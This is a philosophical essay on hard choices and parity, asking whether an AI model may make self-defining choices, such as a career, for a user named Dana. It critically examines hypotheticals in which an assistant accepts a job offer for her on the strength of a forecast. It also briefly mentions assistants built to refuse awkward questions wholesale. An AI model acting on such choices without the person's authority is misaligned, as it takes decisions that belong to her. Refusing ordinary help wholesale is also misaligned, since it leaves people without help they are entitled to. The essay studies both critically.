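Parity also undermines a common way of breaking ties. Chang argues that if law and design were on a par in every respect except salary, higher pay in law wouldn't necessarily make law the better career, for the same reason that the cream didn't settle the choice of sorbet. So the career app's slightly better odds in law needn't decide the matter, even if they are perfectly accurate. If Chang is right, it would be an error in reasoning for an assistant to find no clear winner on most lines of Dana's list of pros and cons and then declare the career with the one small advantage the better choice.

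### If one career really is better

Epistemicists hold that one option in a hard case is better than the other, or that the two are exactly equal, and that we just can't tell which. Their view is simpler than Chang's because it needs no fourth relation, and it offers a natural explanation of the small-improvement test. A bathroom scale that is accurate only to the nearest two kilograms might show 20 for each of two suitcases. If someone adds a paperback to one, the scale may still show 20 for both, even though that suitcase is now heavier than it was. Dana's judgment about careers may be imprecise in the same way.

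Chang answers by making the improvement bigger than the margin of error, adding a second dollop of cream and some cinnamon to the pie. This works fairly well for pie, but for careers the margin of error may be so large that any improvement exceeding it would also settle the choice. For example, Dana might well sign with the studio if it tripled the salary. The epistemicist can also point to people who found out within a year that they had chosen wrongly. The year may have changed some of them, in line with Ji's point about transformative experience, but surely not all.

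An informed AI has the most to offer on the epistemicist account. If design is better for Dana and the AI knows it, the AI is in the position of someone who knows which box holds Fred's diamond, and saying nothing would be unkind. But that wouldn't be enough to justify accepting the studio's offer for her, for two reasons. First, there may be a fact about which career is better that no machine can find out, since whatever hides it from Dana may hide it from everyone. Second, epistemicism is a view about which career is better, not about who is entitled to choose it. People let their friends make choices they think are worse, sometimes even when they don't doubt their own judgment.

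### If "better" is vague

Another rival view also denies that there is a hidden answer, but it does not add a fourth relation. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, the philosopher John Broome (1997) compares an adventurous career with a series of secure ones that differ only in pay. The secure career is better at the top of the series, where the pay is very good, and the adventurous one is better at the bottom, where the pay is very poor. Neither seems better in a zone in the middle. Broome considers two possibilities for that zone. Under what he calls hard indeterminacy, of which parity is a version, it is false that either career is better. Under soft indeterminacy, it is neither true nor false that the secure career is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a reddish-orange patch is red.

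He argued for the soft kind from what he called the collapsing principle, under which X is better than Y if it is false that Y is better than X but not false that X is better than Y. He illustrated it with Canberra, where new suburbs are named after great Australians. If it is false that Wye was greater than Exe, but not false that Exe was greater than Wye, then Exe should obviously get the suburb. That would make no sense unless Exe was greater.

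Suppose the middle zone is hard and has a blurred upper edge. At some salary on that edge, it is false that the adventurous career is better, but not quite false that the secure one is. By the collapsing principle, the secure one is then better, so that salary wasn't on a blurred edge. The edge must therefore be sharp, with an exact dollar at which "better" switches to "not better". Broome finds this hard to believe because nobody could detect where the edge was. He concludes that the zone is vague throughout, though he admits that his own view keeps a less abrupt boundary that is also hard to believe in.

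Broome later accepted a counterexample to the collapsing principle, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*. It comes from Elson, who prefers to holiday in large countries but doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland definitely isn't large, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and France is neither definitely better than Ireland nor definitely not better. The collapsing principle implies that France is definitely better, but that would be true only if France were definitely large. Broome thinks Elson's preference is contrived and the principle may still hold in ordinary cases, but he no longer treats the principle as conclusive.

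Vagueness explains the small-improvement test quite well. On the theory of vagueness that Broome adopts, a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, called sharpenings. One sharpening of "better career for Dana" gives a lot of weight to income, and another gives more to the pleasure of making things. A career is definitely better only if it comes out ahead on every sharpening. An extra $500 from the studio puts design ahead on a few more sharpenings, so it becomes somewhat truer that design is better, but not definitely true. On this view, the first step of Chang's argument is not simply true.

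Broome's newer argument concerns successive choices. Suppose the studio offers Dana a job with paid training, and she turns it down for law. A week later the studio offers the same job without the training, and she gives up law to accept it. She has ended up with a worse version of a job she could have had. If law was on a par with both versions, each decision was permissible and she did nothing wrong, which Broome finds unsatisfactory. If "better" is vague, then on every sharpening one of the two decisions was a mistake, even though there may be no answer as to which. He still allows that she may regret choosing law and reasonably accept a loss to reverse that decision.

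An AI that acts provisionally for Dana could easily produce this sequence by turning down an offer, reconsidering, and then accepting a poorer version of it. The AI would be wise to remember what it has already given up on her behalf, whichever account is right.

Chang and Broome disagree about how much freedom vagueness would give an AI. Chang says that when a choice is indeterminate because a concept is vague, one may resolve it by sharpening the concept arbitrarily. An AI could then sharpen "good career" in favour of law and send the acceptance. Broome's view is less permissive, because in his middle zone permissibility comes in degrees, so the AI ought to lean further toward design as the studio's offer improves. Neither view settles who should sharpen the concept. Deciding how much income matters against the pleasure of making things is close to deciding which ideal to live by, so someone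 who thinks Dana's choice is vague could still want her to make it.

Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, argues that stipulation works differently in hard cases than in vague ones. Stipulating that a man with thinning hair counts as bald resolves the vagueness, but stipulating that law is better than design leaves something unresolved, which she calls a "resolutional remainder". She also thinks hard cases can permit the kind of sequence that worries Broome, whereas vagueness would prohibit it. She and Broome agree fairly closely on what follows from vagueness here, but disagree about whether it counts for or against the view that hard cases are vague.

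This debate is far from settled. Chang grants that many philosophers favour some form of indeterminacy, while Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, says the vagueness view "has not proven popular" and defends it without using the collapsing principle. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts that anyone has to choose between parity and vagueness, and describes a formal model that allows both. For Dana, it matters less which of these two is right than whether epistemicism is. If it is vague which option is better, more facts won't settle her choice, just as they don't turn a borderline case of red into a clear one. They won't settle it under parity either, because the options differ in value without either being better. Only epistemicists think there is an answer that a better-informed machine could find.

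### Commitment, drift and the coin

*Hard Choices* uses a distinction between two sources of reasons to explain how Dana could commit to one of two careers on a par. Given reasons, such as the cost of law school and her enjoyment of drawing, come from outside her will. Will-based reasons come from her commitment. If she commits to some feature of one career, such as making things that strangers enjoy using, that feature also becomes a will-based reason, and she may now have most reason to become a designer. Someone with the same talents and offers could commit to helping people in trouble and have most reason to become a lawyer, and neither would be making a mistake.

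A commitment in this sense isn't a promise, since nobody else has to accept it or even hear about it. It also doesn't bind the person afterwards. In Chang's example, you can commit to building a life with George, who was only a casual fling, and then get cold feet a moment later. The commitment is easy to undo, but things you did because of it, such as marrying George, may not be. This is a problem for an AI that acts quickly on a commitment. If Dana commits to design at breakfast and the AI has turned down her law school place by nine, she will have lost the place even if she changes her mind.

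Chang thinks drifting is also rational. Dana's given reasons don't count decisively against either career, so if she drifted into law she wouldn't be going against them, only failing to use a power she had.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang says that in a hard choice it is "never intrinsically permissible" to flip a coin. She thinks flipping a coin is always intrinsically permissible when a choice is uncertain, incomparable or indeterminate. Choosing under uncertainty, for instance, is like choosing between two black boxes. At first this is hard to reconcile with drift, because if Dana may drift into law because it pleases her parents, it seems odd that she may not flip a coin.

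The explanation is in the word "intrinsically", which Chang uses to mean on the basis of how the options relate to each other, rather than on outside grounds such as saving time or becoming popular. If two options are equal, that is enough to justify tossing a coin, but being on a par is not. A person who drifts is relying on outside grounds, and presumably someone in a great hurry could toss a coin on outside grounds too. So the claim rules out an AI's reasoning that because neither career is better, it doesn't matter which one Dana gets, but it doesn't by itself rule out choosing for her on some other ground, such as a deadline. Forbidding that would require a further argument about whose choice it is.

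### Whether the will can justify anything

If Dana can create a reason by willing it, it seems she could create a reason to do something terrible. Chang raises this problem against Kantians who say that the will is the only source of practical reasons, and who then struggle to explain why people can't will themselves reasons to maim and murder. Chang replies that on her own view given reasons come first, and will-based reasons can decide a matter only where given reasons leave the options on a par. Given reasons don't leave murder on a par with Dana's alternatives. Nor could Dana make a badly paid job with a cruel employer the right one by committing to it, if the law school was clearly better.

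This answers the crude version of the objection, but others remain. One borrows Chang's own complaint against Raz about counting the same reason twice. The pleasure strangers take in good design was already a given reason when Dana compared the careers, and now it counts again because she has committed to it. Chang would reply that this is a second reason, because reasons differ by source as well as by content. Whether this reply avoids double counting depends on whether the will really is a source of reasons.

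The small-improvement test shows that a modest extra consideration doesn't break parity. If a commitment is one more consideration, it must be fairly heavy to break parity, and it is also unclear where Dana would get that weight. Chang says will-based reasons apply once given reasons are on a par, so she may think they work at a second stage, where they have nothing to outweigh. That would solve this problem, though *Hard Choices* leaves the details to her other papers.

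She gives two main arguments that we have this power. The first compares committing with stipulating what a word will mean. Someone who stipulates a meaning assumes that stipulating can succeed, and someone who wills a feature to be a reason likewise assumes that willing can succeed. The second argument is from freedom. If all our reasons came from outside us, we could only discover and obey them, and Kant thought that would make us slaves to them. Neither argument is decisive, because people can assume they have a power they lack, and the argument from freedom is better at showing why we might want the power than that we have it.

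Broome accepts that commitments might create value but thinks they often fail to settle the choice. Dana might commit herself both to beauty and to being useful, and these commitments could favor different careers. He adds that a rational person doesn't need to rank two options before taking one. Buridan's ass, which starved between two piles of hay, was irrational not to take one. So Dana could choose well enough without commitment, and a defender of self-choice who relies on Chang should admit that much of what people do in hard choices may be just picking an option.

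### Advisers who know everything

Many philosophers have tried to define a person's good by what she would want if she were fully informed, since what she actually wants may do her no good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Loeb (1995) finds two intuitions behind these theories. One is that a person's good has its source in what moves her, and the other is that informed motives are better than uninformed ones.

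Extrapolated volition belongs to the same family, though Yudkowsky's improved conditions include more than information. Chang's account supports an argument against using any such theory to make Dana's choice:

1. If Dana's two careers are on a par, full information will leave them on a par, because missing facts were not what made the choice hard.
2. A fully informed Dana would therefore have to commit to one career or drift into it.
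3. Several fully informed Danas, each equally faithful to the real one, could commit to different careers.
4. Nothing in the real Dana picks out one of them as the authority, since the thing that would do so is a commitment she hasn't made.
5. An AI that follows one of them is therefore choosing her ideal, not discovering it.

The first step of the argument depends on a condition that may not hold for a real person. With full information, Dana might find that one career would be miserable, and the facts would then settle the choice. The argument applies only to choices that the facts leave open, so it gives an AI no reason to withhold information.

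Full information may not be possible here. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal that such theories depend on, a "birds-eye point of view" from which a person could survey all her possible lives and know what each would be like to live. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. He argues that a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one can leave her unable to experience another without bias. An idealised Dana who had spent twenty years in court would bring that experience to the studio. Sobel considers a version in which she lives one life, forgets it, and then lives the next. But to compare them, she has to recover her memories, and a person who remembers both careers has a past that no lawyer or designer could have. It isn't obvious that Dana could learn much about either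 career from that person's preference.

Murphy (1999) quotes another of Sobel's worries, that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Dana has one life and perhaps forty working years, and becoming a good advocate matters to her partly because it would take most of those years. Someone who had lived through every career might like both of Dana's possible careers without caring much about either.

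A common fix is to ask what the fully informed Dana would advise the real Dana to want. This helps in some cases. The informed Dana has no use for a careers fair, for example, but she could still recommend one. It doesn't help much when she sees two careers as on a par, because she then has to commit on someone else's behalf. She might well refuse and tell the AI to let the real Dana decide.

The third step is plausible for the same reason that Fred's different possible histories could end in different AIs. One simulated Dana reads a great courtroom memoir first and interprets every later fact through it, while another starts with a week in a print workshop. Both eventually learn everything. If they choose different careers, the AI can't favor one choice on the grounds that the Dana who made it knew more.

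A defender of extrapolation may not be able to answer the fourth step by using the method Dana herself would endorse for working out what she wants, because she may be as torn about methods as about careers. She may trust cool analysis on some days and her enthusiasm on others. Asking an idealised Dana doesn't help either, because the AI would again have to choose which version of her to ask.

The defender's best reply is that the simulated Danas may converge anyway. On many questions they probably would. Perhaps none of them wants to defend polluters or design slot machines, and an AI could rule those out without choosing between the two ideals. But even if nearly all of them chose law, Dana could still say that she doesn't want to become that person. She might be foolish to ignore so many well-informed versions of herself, but it isn't clear that they have any authority over her that she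 doesn't give them.

### Acting on a forecast

Convergence raises a harder problem, because it would make Dana predictable. Suppose an AI has forecast the decisions of thousands of people as torn as she is and has been right 98% of the time. In January it forecasts that she will commit to design in May, after several unhappy months. The studio's offer of a place expires in March, and the AI has been unable to get the deadline extended. May the AI accept the place for her now?

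There is a good case for letting the AI accept the place for Dana. She would avoid the unhappy months and get the place she would otherwise wish she had taken. The AI would be following her will, not its own opinion of graphic design. The commitment would be no less hers for being predictable, since her oldest friend might have made the same forecast. People also act on such forecasts often. A man who accepts a dinner invitation for his wife because he knows she will want to go hasn't usually wronged her.

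Someone who argues this way assumes that Dana is the author of her life if it matches what she would choose. On that assumption, the AI is like a secretary who signs a letter exactly as his employer would have.

The argument that better information could not settle the choice begins with timing. In January, Dana's reasons are on a par, and the AI has the same given reasons as she does plus a prediction. If Chang is right, the reason that will favour design comes into existence only when Dana commits. Even an accurate forecast that a man will promise to pay you $100 doesn't entitle you to the money today. Likewise, a commitment that Dana will make in May doesn't authorise anything in January. On this view, a life that matches Dana's will is not one she has authored unless she has exercised that will.

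The AI may also be forecasting the wrong thing. It can check its forecasts only against records of which career people entered, and someone who commits to law would leave the same record as someone who drifts into it. If most of the 98 correct forecasts were of drifters, the AI has become very good at predicting who will enter the career their parents want. Someone who says yes because the AI follows Dana's will needs it to predict her will, which is much harder than predicting her enrolment.

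The case for no also has a weakness. Dana could commit to design after the AI had accepted the place, as people commit to children they didn't select or to towns they happened to grow up in. Chang's account seems to allow this, so the AI would have removed Dana's chance to commit to design over law while both were available, but not her ability to commit to design at all. The underlying disagreement between the two sides is about how much that chance matters. Losing it could be acceptable to someone who cares mainly that Dana ends up wholeheartedly behind her life, but not to someone who thinks she makes herself who she is by choosing between the two ideals.

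Telling Dana the forecast avoids acting behind her back, but it also influences the choice the AI was forecasting. She may be relieved and treat the forecast as a verdict, or she may resent it and apply for a clerkship. The AI could predict her reaction and choose its words accordingly, but it would then be hard to say that it was only reporting. It could more safely tell her that the place closes in March and ask what she wants to do. She might tell it to accept whichever career it thinks she will choose. For someone who sees authorship as a match, that authorisation would be enough. For Chang, it would depend on whether Dana had put herself behind that answer or had drifted into giving it.

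## Philosophical argument: which choices define a person

A husband can accept a dinner invitation on his wife's behalf, but it is much less clear that an AI may choose a career for Dana. Parity between the options doesn't explain the difference, because two desserts can also be on a par. If a waiter chose the sorbet for Dana, she would lose the chance to make a hard choice, but nothing else important.

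Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes hard choices from big ones. Choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Ethiopia can be hard even though little depends on it. Marrying the person you love is a big decision, but it may be easy.

An easy choice can still be one that nobody else should make. Suppose Dana's partner proposes by text message while Dana is on a plane, and her assistant is almost certain that she will say yes. The assistant still should not accept for her, because her partner wants to hear the answer from Dana. Although a lawyer with the right authority could sign an employment contract in her name, nobody could agree to love someone in her name. Difficulty is therefore not enough to make a choice self-defining, and it is not the only reason to leave a choice to the person.

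Chang would disagree that small choices don't count. In *Hard Choices* she writes that it tells us something about a person whether he commits to the social meaning of a Mohawk or just takes whatever cut the salon is offering that day. That is plausible for the Mohawk, but if all such choices were off limits, an AI under the strict rule couldn't recommend even ordinary purchases like a toaster.

### Sartre's student

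Philosophers looking for a better criterion often return to an example from Sartre's *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946). During the Second World War, a pupil came to Sartre for advice. His elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the young man wanted to avenge him. His father was on bad terms with his mother and inclined to collaborate with the Germans. His mother lived alone with him, and he was her only comfort. He could stay with her or leave for England and join the Free French.

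If he stayed, whatever he did for his mother would certainly help her, but if he left, he might get stuck in a Spanish camp on the way or spend the war filling in forms. He was also torn between a morality of devotion to a particular person and one that was wider in scope but easier to dispute.

Sartre argues that no general doctrine could settle the student's choice. Under Christian doctrine, he should love his neighbour and take the harder road, but both his mother and his fellow fighters were his neighbours, and it wasn't obvious which road was harder. Kant would tell him to treat people as ends and never merely as means, but he risked treating the soldiers fighting for him as means if he stayed, or his mother if he left.

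The student fell back on his feelings. He would stay if he loved his mother enough to give up everything else, and otherwise he would go. Sartre replied that the student couldn't measure this love beforehand, because only staying would prove it was strong enough to make him stay. He argued that our actions form our feelings, so we can't consult our feelings to decide how to act. Sartre told the student that he was free and should choose, "that is to say, invent".

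If Sartre is right, an AI can't find the right career for Dana by estimating how strongly she feels about each one. But he seems to overstate the point, because people can learn something from their feelings before they act on them, even if acting then changes how they feel. The student might have known from experience that he couldn't bear a month at home, and Dana might know that arguing with strangers makes her ill.

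Sartre also thinks that asking for advice is a way of choosing. Some priests collaborated, some resisted and some waited to see which way things would go, so anyone who picked a priest to consult had a fair idea of what he would hear. By the same reasoning, Dana would already be leaning toward law if she took her question to an uncle who is a judge. But she may well ask the assistant that came with her phone, with no idea which career it tends to recommend. She would then get a recommendation without having committed herself to anything by asking.

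### Taylor's reply and strong evaluation

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in a 1976 essay that Sartre's example counted against Sartre. Middelkoop (2020) sets out this objection in *A Phenomenological Defence of Radical Re-evaluation*. If the student had created both claims on him by his own choice, he could end his dilemma whenever he liked by declaring that one of them no longer applied. He can't do that, because his mother's need makes a claim on him whatever he decides. On Middelkoop's reading, Sartre's mistake was to locate every reason for choosing in the person who chooses.

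This objection is strong against the idea that choosing creates all value, but much weaker against the idea that choosing creates some of it. The student doesn't decide whether his mother matters, but he may still decide whether he will be a devoted son or a soldier. Chang's view allows for both, because it holds that commitment operates only where given reasons leave the options on a par.

Taylor's own account relies on what he calls strong evaluation. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, explains it with a man eating ice cream on a beach. When he picks vanilla over strawberry because he feels like it, Taylor calls this weak evaluation. When he sees a child drowning, he thinks saving her is worthier than finishing his ice cream, and he wants to be someone who sees it that way. A strong evaluator ranks desires, motives or whole styles of life as higher or lower, noble or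 base. Taylor holds that these standards, unlike a taste for vanilla, don't depend on what the man happens to want or choose, so he can't dismiss them just because he doesn't feel like caring about drowning people.

Taylor's criterion excludes the desserts and the toaster. But the drowning child is a counterexample. Hardly any choice involves a stronger evaluation, yet any decent person would save her, whether they hoped to be a lawyer, a designer or a monk. Strong evaluation identifies the kind of thing at stake when Dana chooses between two lives, but not which choices are still open to her.

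*Human agents as strong evaluators* (2008), a book chapter, discusses Taylor's claim that a person with no framework of strong evaluations would be in an "identity crisis". This suggests checking what is at stake in a choice by imagining that the person no longer cared about what draws them to the options. If Dana lost her taste for sorbet, she would order something else, but if she stopped caring about everything that draws her to law and to design, she might hardly know who she was.

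### Identification, authorship and change

Taylor built on the work of Harry Frankfurt, who, as Meijer explains, pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want not to want it. For Frankfurt, a person identifies with a desire when she wants it to be the one that moves her, as the smoker does with her desire to quit. She is wholehearted when no part of her opposes that desire.

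Wholeheartedness would be a poor test for self-defining choices, because some people define themselves through choices they are never wholehearted about. Sartre's student might join the Free French, fight bravely and grieve over his mother for the rest of his life, but his choice would still have made him a soldier.

Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of his own life, shaping it through many decisions over the years. This requires a decent range of options and freedom from coercion and manipulation. *Choice and circumstance* (1998) illustrates why options matter with an applicant who had offers from two graduate programmes in philosophy. He turned one down but thanked it for giving him a choice. His gratitude seems natural but also puzzling, since he would presumably have gone to the same place without the offer he declined. Raz's view can explain it, because with only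 one offer the applicant would have played less of a part in deciding where he went.

But a person is the author of their life as a whole, so a designer can't use the idea of authorship to determine which decisions an AI should leave to that person. A woman can be the author of her life and still let her employer pick the city she works in.

Robert Kane's notion of a self-forming action is closer to what a designer needs. A person performs one when she is torn between competing visions of what to do or become, nothing beforehand determines which she will choose, and her choice shapes the will she acts from later. Dana's choice fits this description better than Kane's own best-known example, in which a businesswoman hurrying to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley and has to choose between helping and getting to the meeting. If the businesswoman already believes she should stop,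 her ambition is closer to a temptation than to a rival ideal. Kane's requirement that nothing determine the choice beforehand is also awkward here, because Dana would still have to choose between two acceptance letters and two lives even if physicists proved that everything she does has a prior cause.

A choice may define a person without changing her, as when a painter turns down a job abroad so that she can go on living exactly as before. A test based on L. A. Paul's work could miss such choices, because it would count a choice as self-defining only if it led to a transformative experience, such as becoming a parent. Transformative experiences also don't always come from choices, since an accident can transform someone who chose nothing.

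A cruder test, which Yudkowsky hinted at in 2004, is a choice's reach, meaning how many later decisions depend on it. But some decisions may depend on it only by chance. Dana's choice of flat could determine whom she marries, if she happens to meet a neighbour on the stairs, but she can't choose a flat with that in mind. It makes more sense to count only the later decisions she could foresee making differently because she would have become a different sort of person.

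### The tests applied

Two further cases challenge these tests. In one, a devout woman refuses a life-saving blood transfusion because her religion forbids it, and she has no doubts. In the other, an assistant asks a father each evening whether he wants to answer his work messages. He says yes on 250 evenings a year for six years, and misses his daughter's bedtime 1,500 times.

| Test | Sartre's student | Law or design | Smoker who wants to quit | Refusal of a transfusion | The father's evenings |
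|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (Chang) | Probably | Probably | No, quitting seems better to him | No, refusing seems right to her | Perhaps on some evenings |
| Strong evaluation (Taylor) | Yes | Usually | Yes, and he has ranked the options | Yes, and she has ranked the options | Yes, if he stops to think |
| Identification (Frankfurt) | Still open | Still open | He sides with quitting | She sides with her faith | He may never have considered it |
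| Part authorship (Raz) | Yes, as far as the war allows | Yes | Yes, though addiction weakens it | Yes, if nobody is pressuring her | Yes, taken together |
| Self-forming action (Kane) | Yes | Yes | Possibly, each time he struggles | No, she isn't torn | Seldom |
| Transformative experience (Paul) | Very likely | Very likely | Perhaps | She may not live to change | Gradual change, with no one experience |
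| Reach | Large | Large | Moderate | None if she dies | Small each evening, large over six years |

The smoker is the easiest case for a helper, who can remind him of his plan and keep him away from the tobacconist. The case would be harder if he were a painter who saw long nights of smoking and talking as part of the life he wanted, but who also wanted to live to meet his grandchildren. He would then have two conflicting ideals, and a helper who hid his cigarettes would be favoring one of them.

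The refusal shows that the most protected choices needn't be self-defining in the strict sense. Most people would want an AI to be even stricter about leaving this decision to the woman than about leaving Dana's career to Dana, although the woman is acting on an ideal she already has rather than choosing between ideals. In Due Course's *Charles Taylor*, by a philosopher who wrote a book with Taylor, offers a reason: "meaning-giving beliefs and commitments", religious or secular, make up the core of a person's moral identity and deserve protection as matters of conscience. Her right to refuse treatment doesn't depend on whether she was ever torn, so a designer shouldn't make it depend on a theory of hard choices.

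The father's evenings are the hardest case, because almost every test examines choices one at a time, and he never decided to be someone who worked through bedtime. Sartre says that a man is "nothing else but the sum of his actions", and that a coward makes himself one by giving way. He adds that no particular action commits a person altogether. An assistant is also much more likely to handle small requests like the father's than to send a letter accepting a career, so a principle that covered only dramatic choices could miss much of an AI's effect on who people become.

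### Whether people find themselves or make themselves

One objection is that people may discover who they are rather than choose it. Many describe their biggest decisions as discoveries. A man who comes out at forty doesn't usually think he has just decided to be gay, and a lawyer who retrains as a designer may say she was a designer all along. If people do discover who they are, an AI that has read ten years of Dana's messages might find out who she is before she does.

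Sartre rejects the idea of a hidden self. He says Racine's genius is the series of plays he wrote, and that there was no unwritten tragedy inside him. But Sartre also gives the other side some support when he says that a conscious wish to marry or join a party is probably the result of an earlier and "more spontaneous decision". An AI might notice signs of such a decision in how Dana spends her Sundays before she notices them herself.

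Sartre later came to doubt how free people are. In the interview *Itinerary of a Thought*, he recalls re-reading a preface in which he had claimed that a man is always free to choose whether to be a traitor, and says he could hardly believe he had thought so. He explains that the Resistance had made the claim look true, because a Frenchman was either for the Germans or against them, and the only question was whether he had the courage. By the time of the interview, he thought it was false that people always have a choice. His change of mind is a reason not to base the design principle on unlimited self-creation, though it doesn't prove that selves are fixed.

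Taylor's position is between the two. He thinks that a person who questions her most basic evaluations has no definite yardstick to apply. She relies on her "deepest unstructured sense of what is important" (Taylor, quoted in Middelkoop), which she is still trying to put into words. So there is something to find, but nobody could state it yet. If Dana tries saying "I want to be useful" and then "I want to make beautiful things", each will bring out a different part of what she cares about, and the words she settles on will affect what she notices afterwards.

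This suggests that an AI could know Dana better than she does on some points without being entitled to choose for her. If she has felt sick before every mock trial for three years and blamed the coffee, the AI should point out the pattern. But the pattern doesn't settle whether she is a designer. Sartre knew a Jesuit who had grown up poor, suffered in love and failed his military examination. The man took these failures as a sign that God meant him for the religious life. Sartre points out that the man could equally have concluded that he should become a carpenter or a revolutionary. An AI that told Dana her nausea meant she was "really" an artist would be interpreting a sign for her, and the interpretation would be the AI's own even if it was right about the nausea.

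The man who comes out at forty is a harder case, because he probably was discovering a fact. He still had to decide whether to tell his wife and what sort of life to lead. Even so, a machine that announced the fact before he was ready could do him serious harm.

### Family, tradition and harm to others

The principle can also look like one culture's idea of a good life. A woman may want her parents to help choose her husband, or want to become a doctor because her family has produced doctors for four generations. She may think that people who try to define themselves without regard to others misunderstand what it means to belong to a family or community.

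Taylor partly agrees with her. According to City Journal's *Charles Taylor at 90*, he thinks people choose within "horizons of significance", and that their choices matter only if people recognise some values as independent of themselves. Raz's phrase "part author" also allows for other authors. So an AI that answered every question about marriage with "only you can decide this" would steer people toward individualism while claiming not to influence them.

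But some people have never had a chance to decide how much say tradition should have. De Beauvoir (1947), in *The Ethics of Ambiguity*, describes people kept in servitude and ignorance by others, who can exercise their freedom only within a world set up before them and without them. Her examples include women in many societies who can only submit to laws, gods and customs that men created. A woman who asks her parents to choose her spouse because she trusts them is sharing authorship of that choice if she knows she could refuse their candidate, but not if she has never heard of anyone refusing.

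An AI will often struggle to tell these two women apart because both may type the same request. It can reasonably help the first involve her parents and make sure the second could learn about her alternatives if she asked. In either case, a woman's decision to delegate the choice to her parents doesn't entitle the AI to make it for her. Her parents will attend the wedding and may help raise the children, and their involvement in her life is part of what she wants when she asks them. An AI couldn't give her that even if its judgment matched theirs exactly.

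A different worry is that self-defining choices can harm other people. The student's decision to fight might plunge his mother into despair, and she had no say in it. More alarmingly, someone might define himself by joining a violent militia. If self-defining choices deserve special respect, that may seem to excuse the harm they cause.

The principle concerns who should choose among the options a person may permissibly take, and it doesn't make any option permissible. Taylor's point about the student applies here, since other people's claims on us don't disappear when we choose an ideal that ignores them. An AI can refuse to help someone join the militia for the same reasons it would refuse to help a bored man join on a whim. And if Dana had a child to support, she would owe that support whether she worked as a lawyer or a designer.

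The mother's despair is less clear-cut. It is a serious harm, but a grown man usually has the right to leave home, and nearly every choice about how to live disappoints somebody. If any harm to others excluded a choice from the class, almost no choices would remain in it. A better threshold is harm that would justify interfering even if the choice were not self-defining. Below that threshold, an AI could help the student think about what his mother would need if he left and who else might look after her, without using her grief to push him toward staying.

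### Who should classify a choice

Someone has to recognise a choice as self-defining before an assistant can hand it back. Dana has better evidence about whether two of her ideals conflict, because she feels the conflict. The assistant may have better evidence about the choice's reach, because it can look up how many people who took a given internship stayed in that profession. Neither can rely on a list of topics because, as Goodman points out, there is no obvious way to tell in advance when a person will face a hard choice.

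If Dana decides which choices define her, she will sometimes miss one. She might take a summer job in a law office purely for the money, and realise three years later that it led her to become a lawyer. People can also claim too much. A heavy drinker could tell his assistant that drinking is part of who he is, mainly so that it stops bringing up the harm to his liver. These mistakes can be serious, but they are people's own, and people can tell the assistant something different the next day.

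An AI that fails to recognize a self-defining choice can do more damage in less time. If it treats Dana's two offers as a question about salary, it may accept one and decline the other within hours. If it makes the opposite mistake and asks her to reflect on a minor purchase, such as a toaster, it becomes a nuisance. It can also make a choice feel important when it wasn't before. A teenager who only wanted her hair out of her eyes may start to worry about it if an assistant tells her that she is deciding who to be.

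Scale makes the AI's errors worse. One person's misjudgement mostly affects her own life, but an assistant with millions of users may make the same mistake with all of them. Its developer also has a stake in how it classifies choices. A company that sells convenience has a reason to treat as few choices as possible as self-defining, while a company worried about blame has a reason to treat every awkward question as self-defining and decline to help.

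A sensible arrangement would let either the person or the assistant classify a choice as self-defining, but let only the person reverse that. When Dana asks her assistant to deal with whichever deadline comes first, it could say that the two deadlines seem to involve two different careers, and ask whether she wants to decide between them before it sends anything. If she replies that she settled on design last week and has just been putting off the paperwork, it should get on with the paperwork. The question is worth asking because it takes her ten seconds to answer, and wrongly declining an offer could lose her a career.

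Some people will dismiss every question, much as they accept terms and conditions without reading them. The design principle can't prevent that, and an assistant that insisted on an answer would be overruling the person in the name of letting her define herself. An assistant can reduce the problem by asking rarely, and only before steps that are hard to undo.

### The narrowest and the widest definition

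On the narrowest definition these arguments support, a choice is self-defining only if the person is torn between two of her own ideals, neither the facts nor her duties to others settle the matter, and she could foresee that many of her later decisions would depend on it. This definition includes the choices of Dana and Sartre's student but excludes the smoker and the father's evenings. It also excludes the transfusion and the marriage proposal, which other protections already cover. An assistant would need to notice when a question about deadlines involves a choice between two possible lives, ask about that choice once, and take no irreversible step until it had an answer. Because such choices are fairly rare, a designer could apply even the strict rule to them without making the assistant useless.

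The widest defensible definition covers any choice or series of choices through which a person forms, confirms or changes her ideals, whether or not she feels torn. It includes the transfusion, the Mohawk if its wearer cares about it, and all 1,500 of the father's evenings. No designer could apply the strict rule this broadly, because the assistant would have to hand back much of what people asked it to do. The assistant would need another way to protect the father, perhaps by telling him every few months how often he has worked through bedtime and asking whether he wants to keep the evening prompt.

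To point out such patterns, the assistant would need years of records about him, and its designer would have to decide which patterns to mention. If the assistant counted the missed bedtimes but never mentioned that those evenings had earned him a promotion he was proud of, it would be favoring one kind of person he wanted to be over another.

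## Formal models: how a machine could recognise such a choice and hand it back

Even on the narrowest definition, an assistant has to notice that Dana is torn between two careers and that neither is simply better for her. Most decision-making software cannot represent this. It scores each option and picks the highest, so it always finds a winner or a tie.

### One number for each option

Economists and computer scientists usually describe a rational agent with a utility function, which assigns each option a number for how desirable it is. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If the function gives law and design 70 each, the careers are tied, and a $500 raise that lifts design to 70.1 makes design the right choice. But the small-improvement test suggests that Dana would still be torn after the raise, and no utility function can describe that.

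Goodman builds his argument about AI on this mismatch. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, that number is a reward. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has proposed that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of some reward, and Goodman replies that this is false of hard choices. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has spoken of solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, but Goodman thinks hard choices would remain unsolved.

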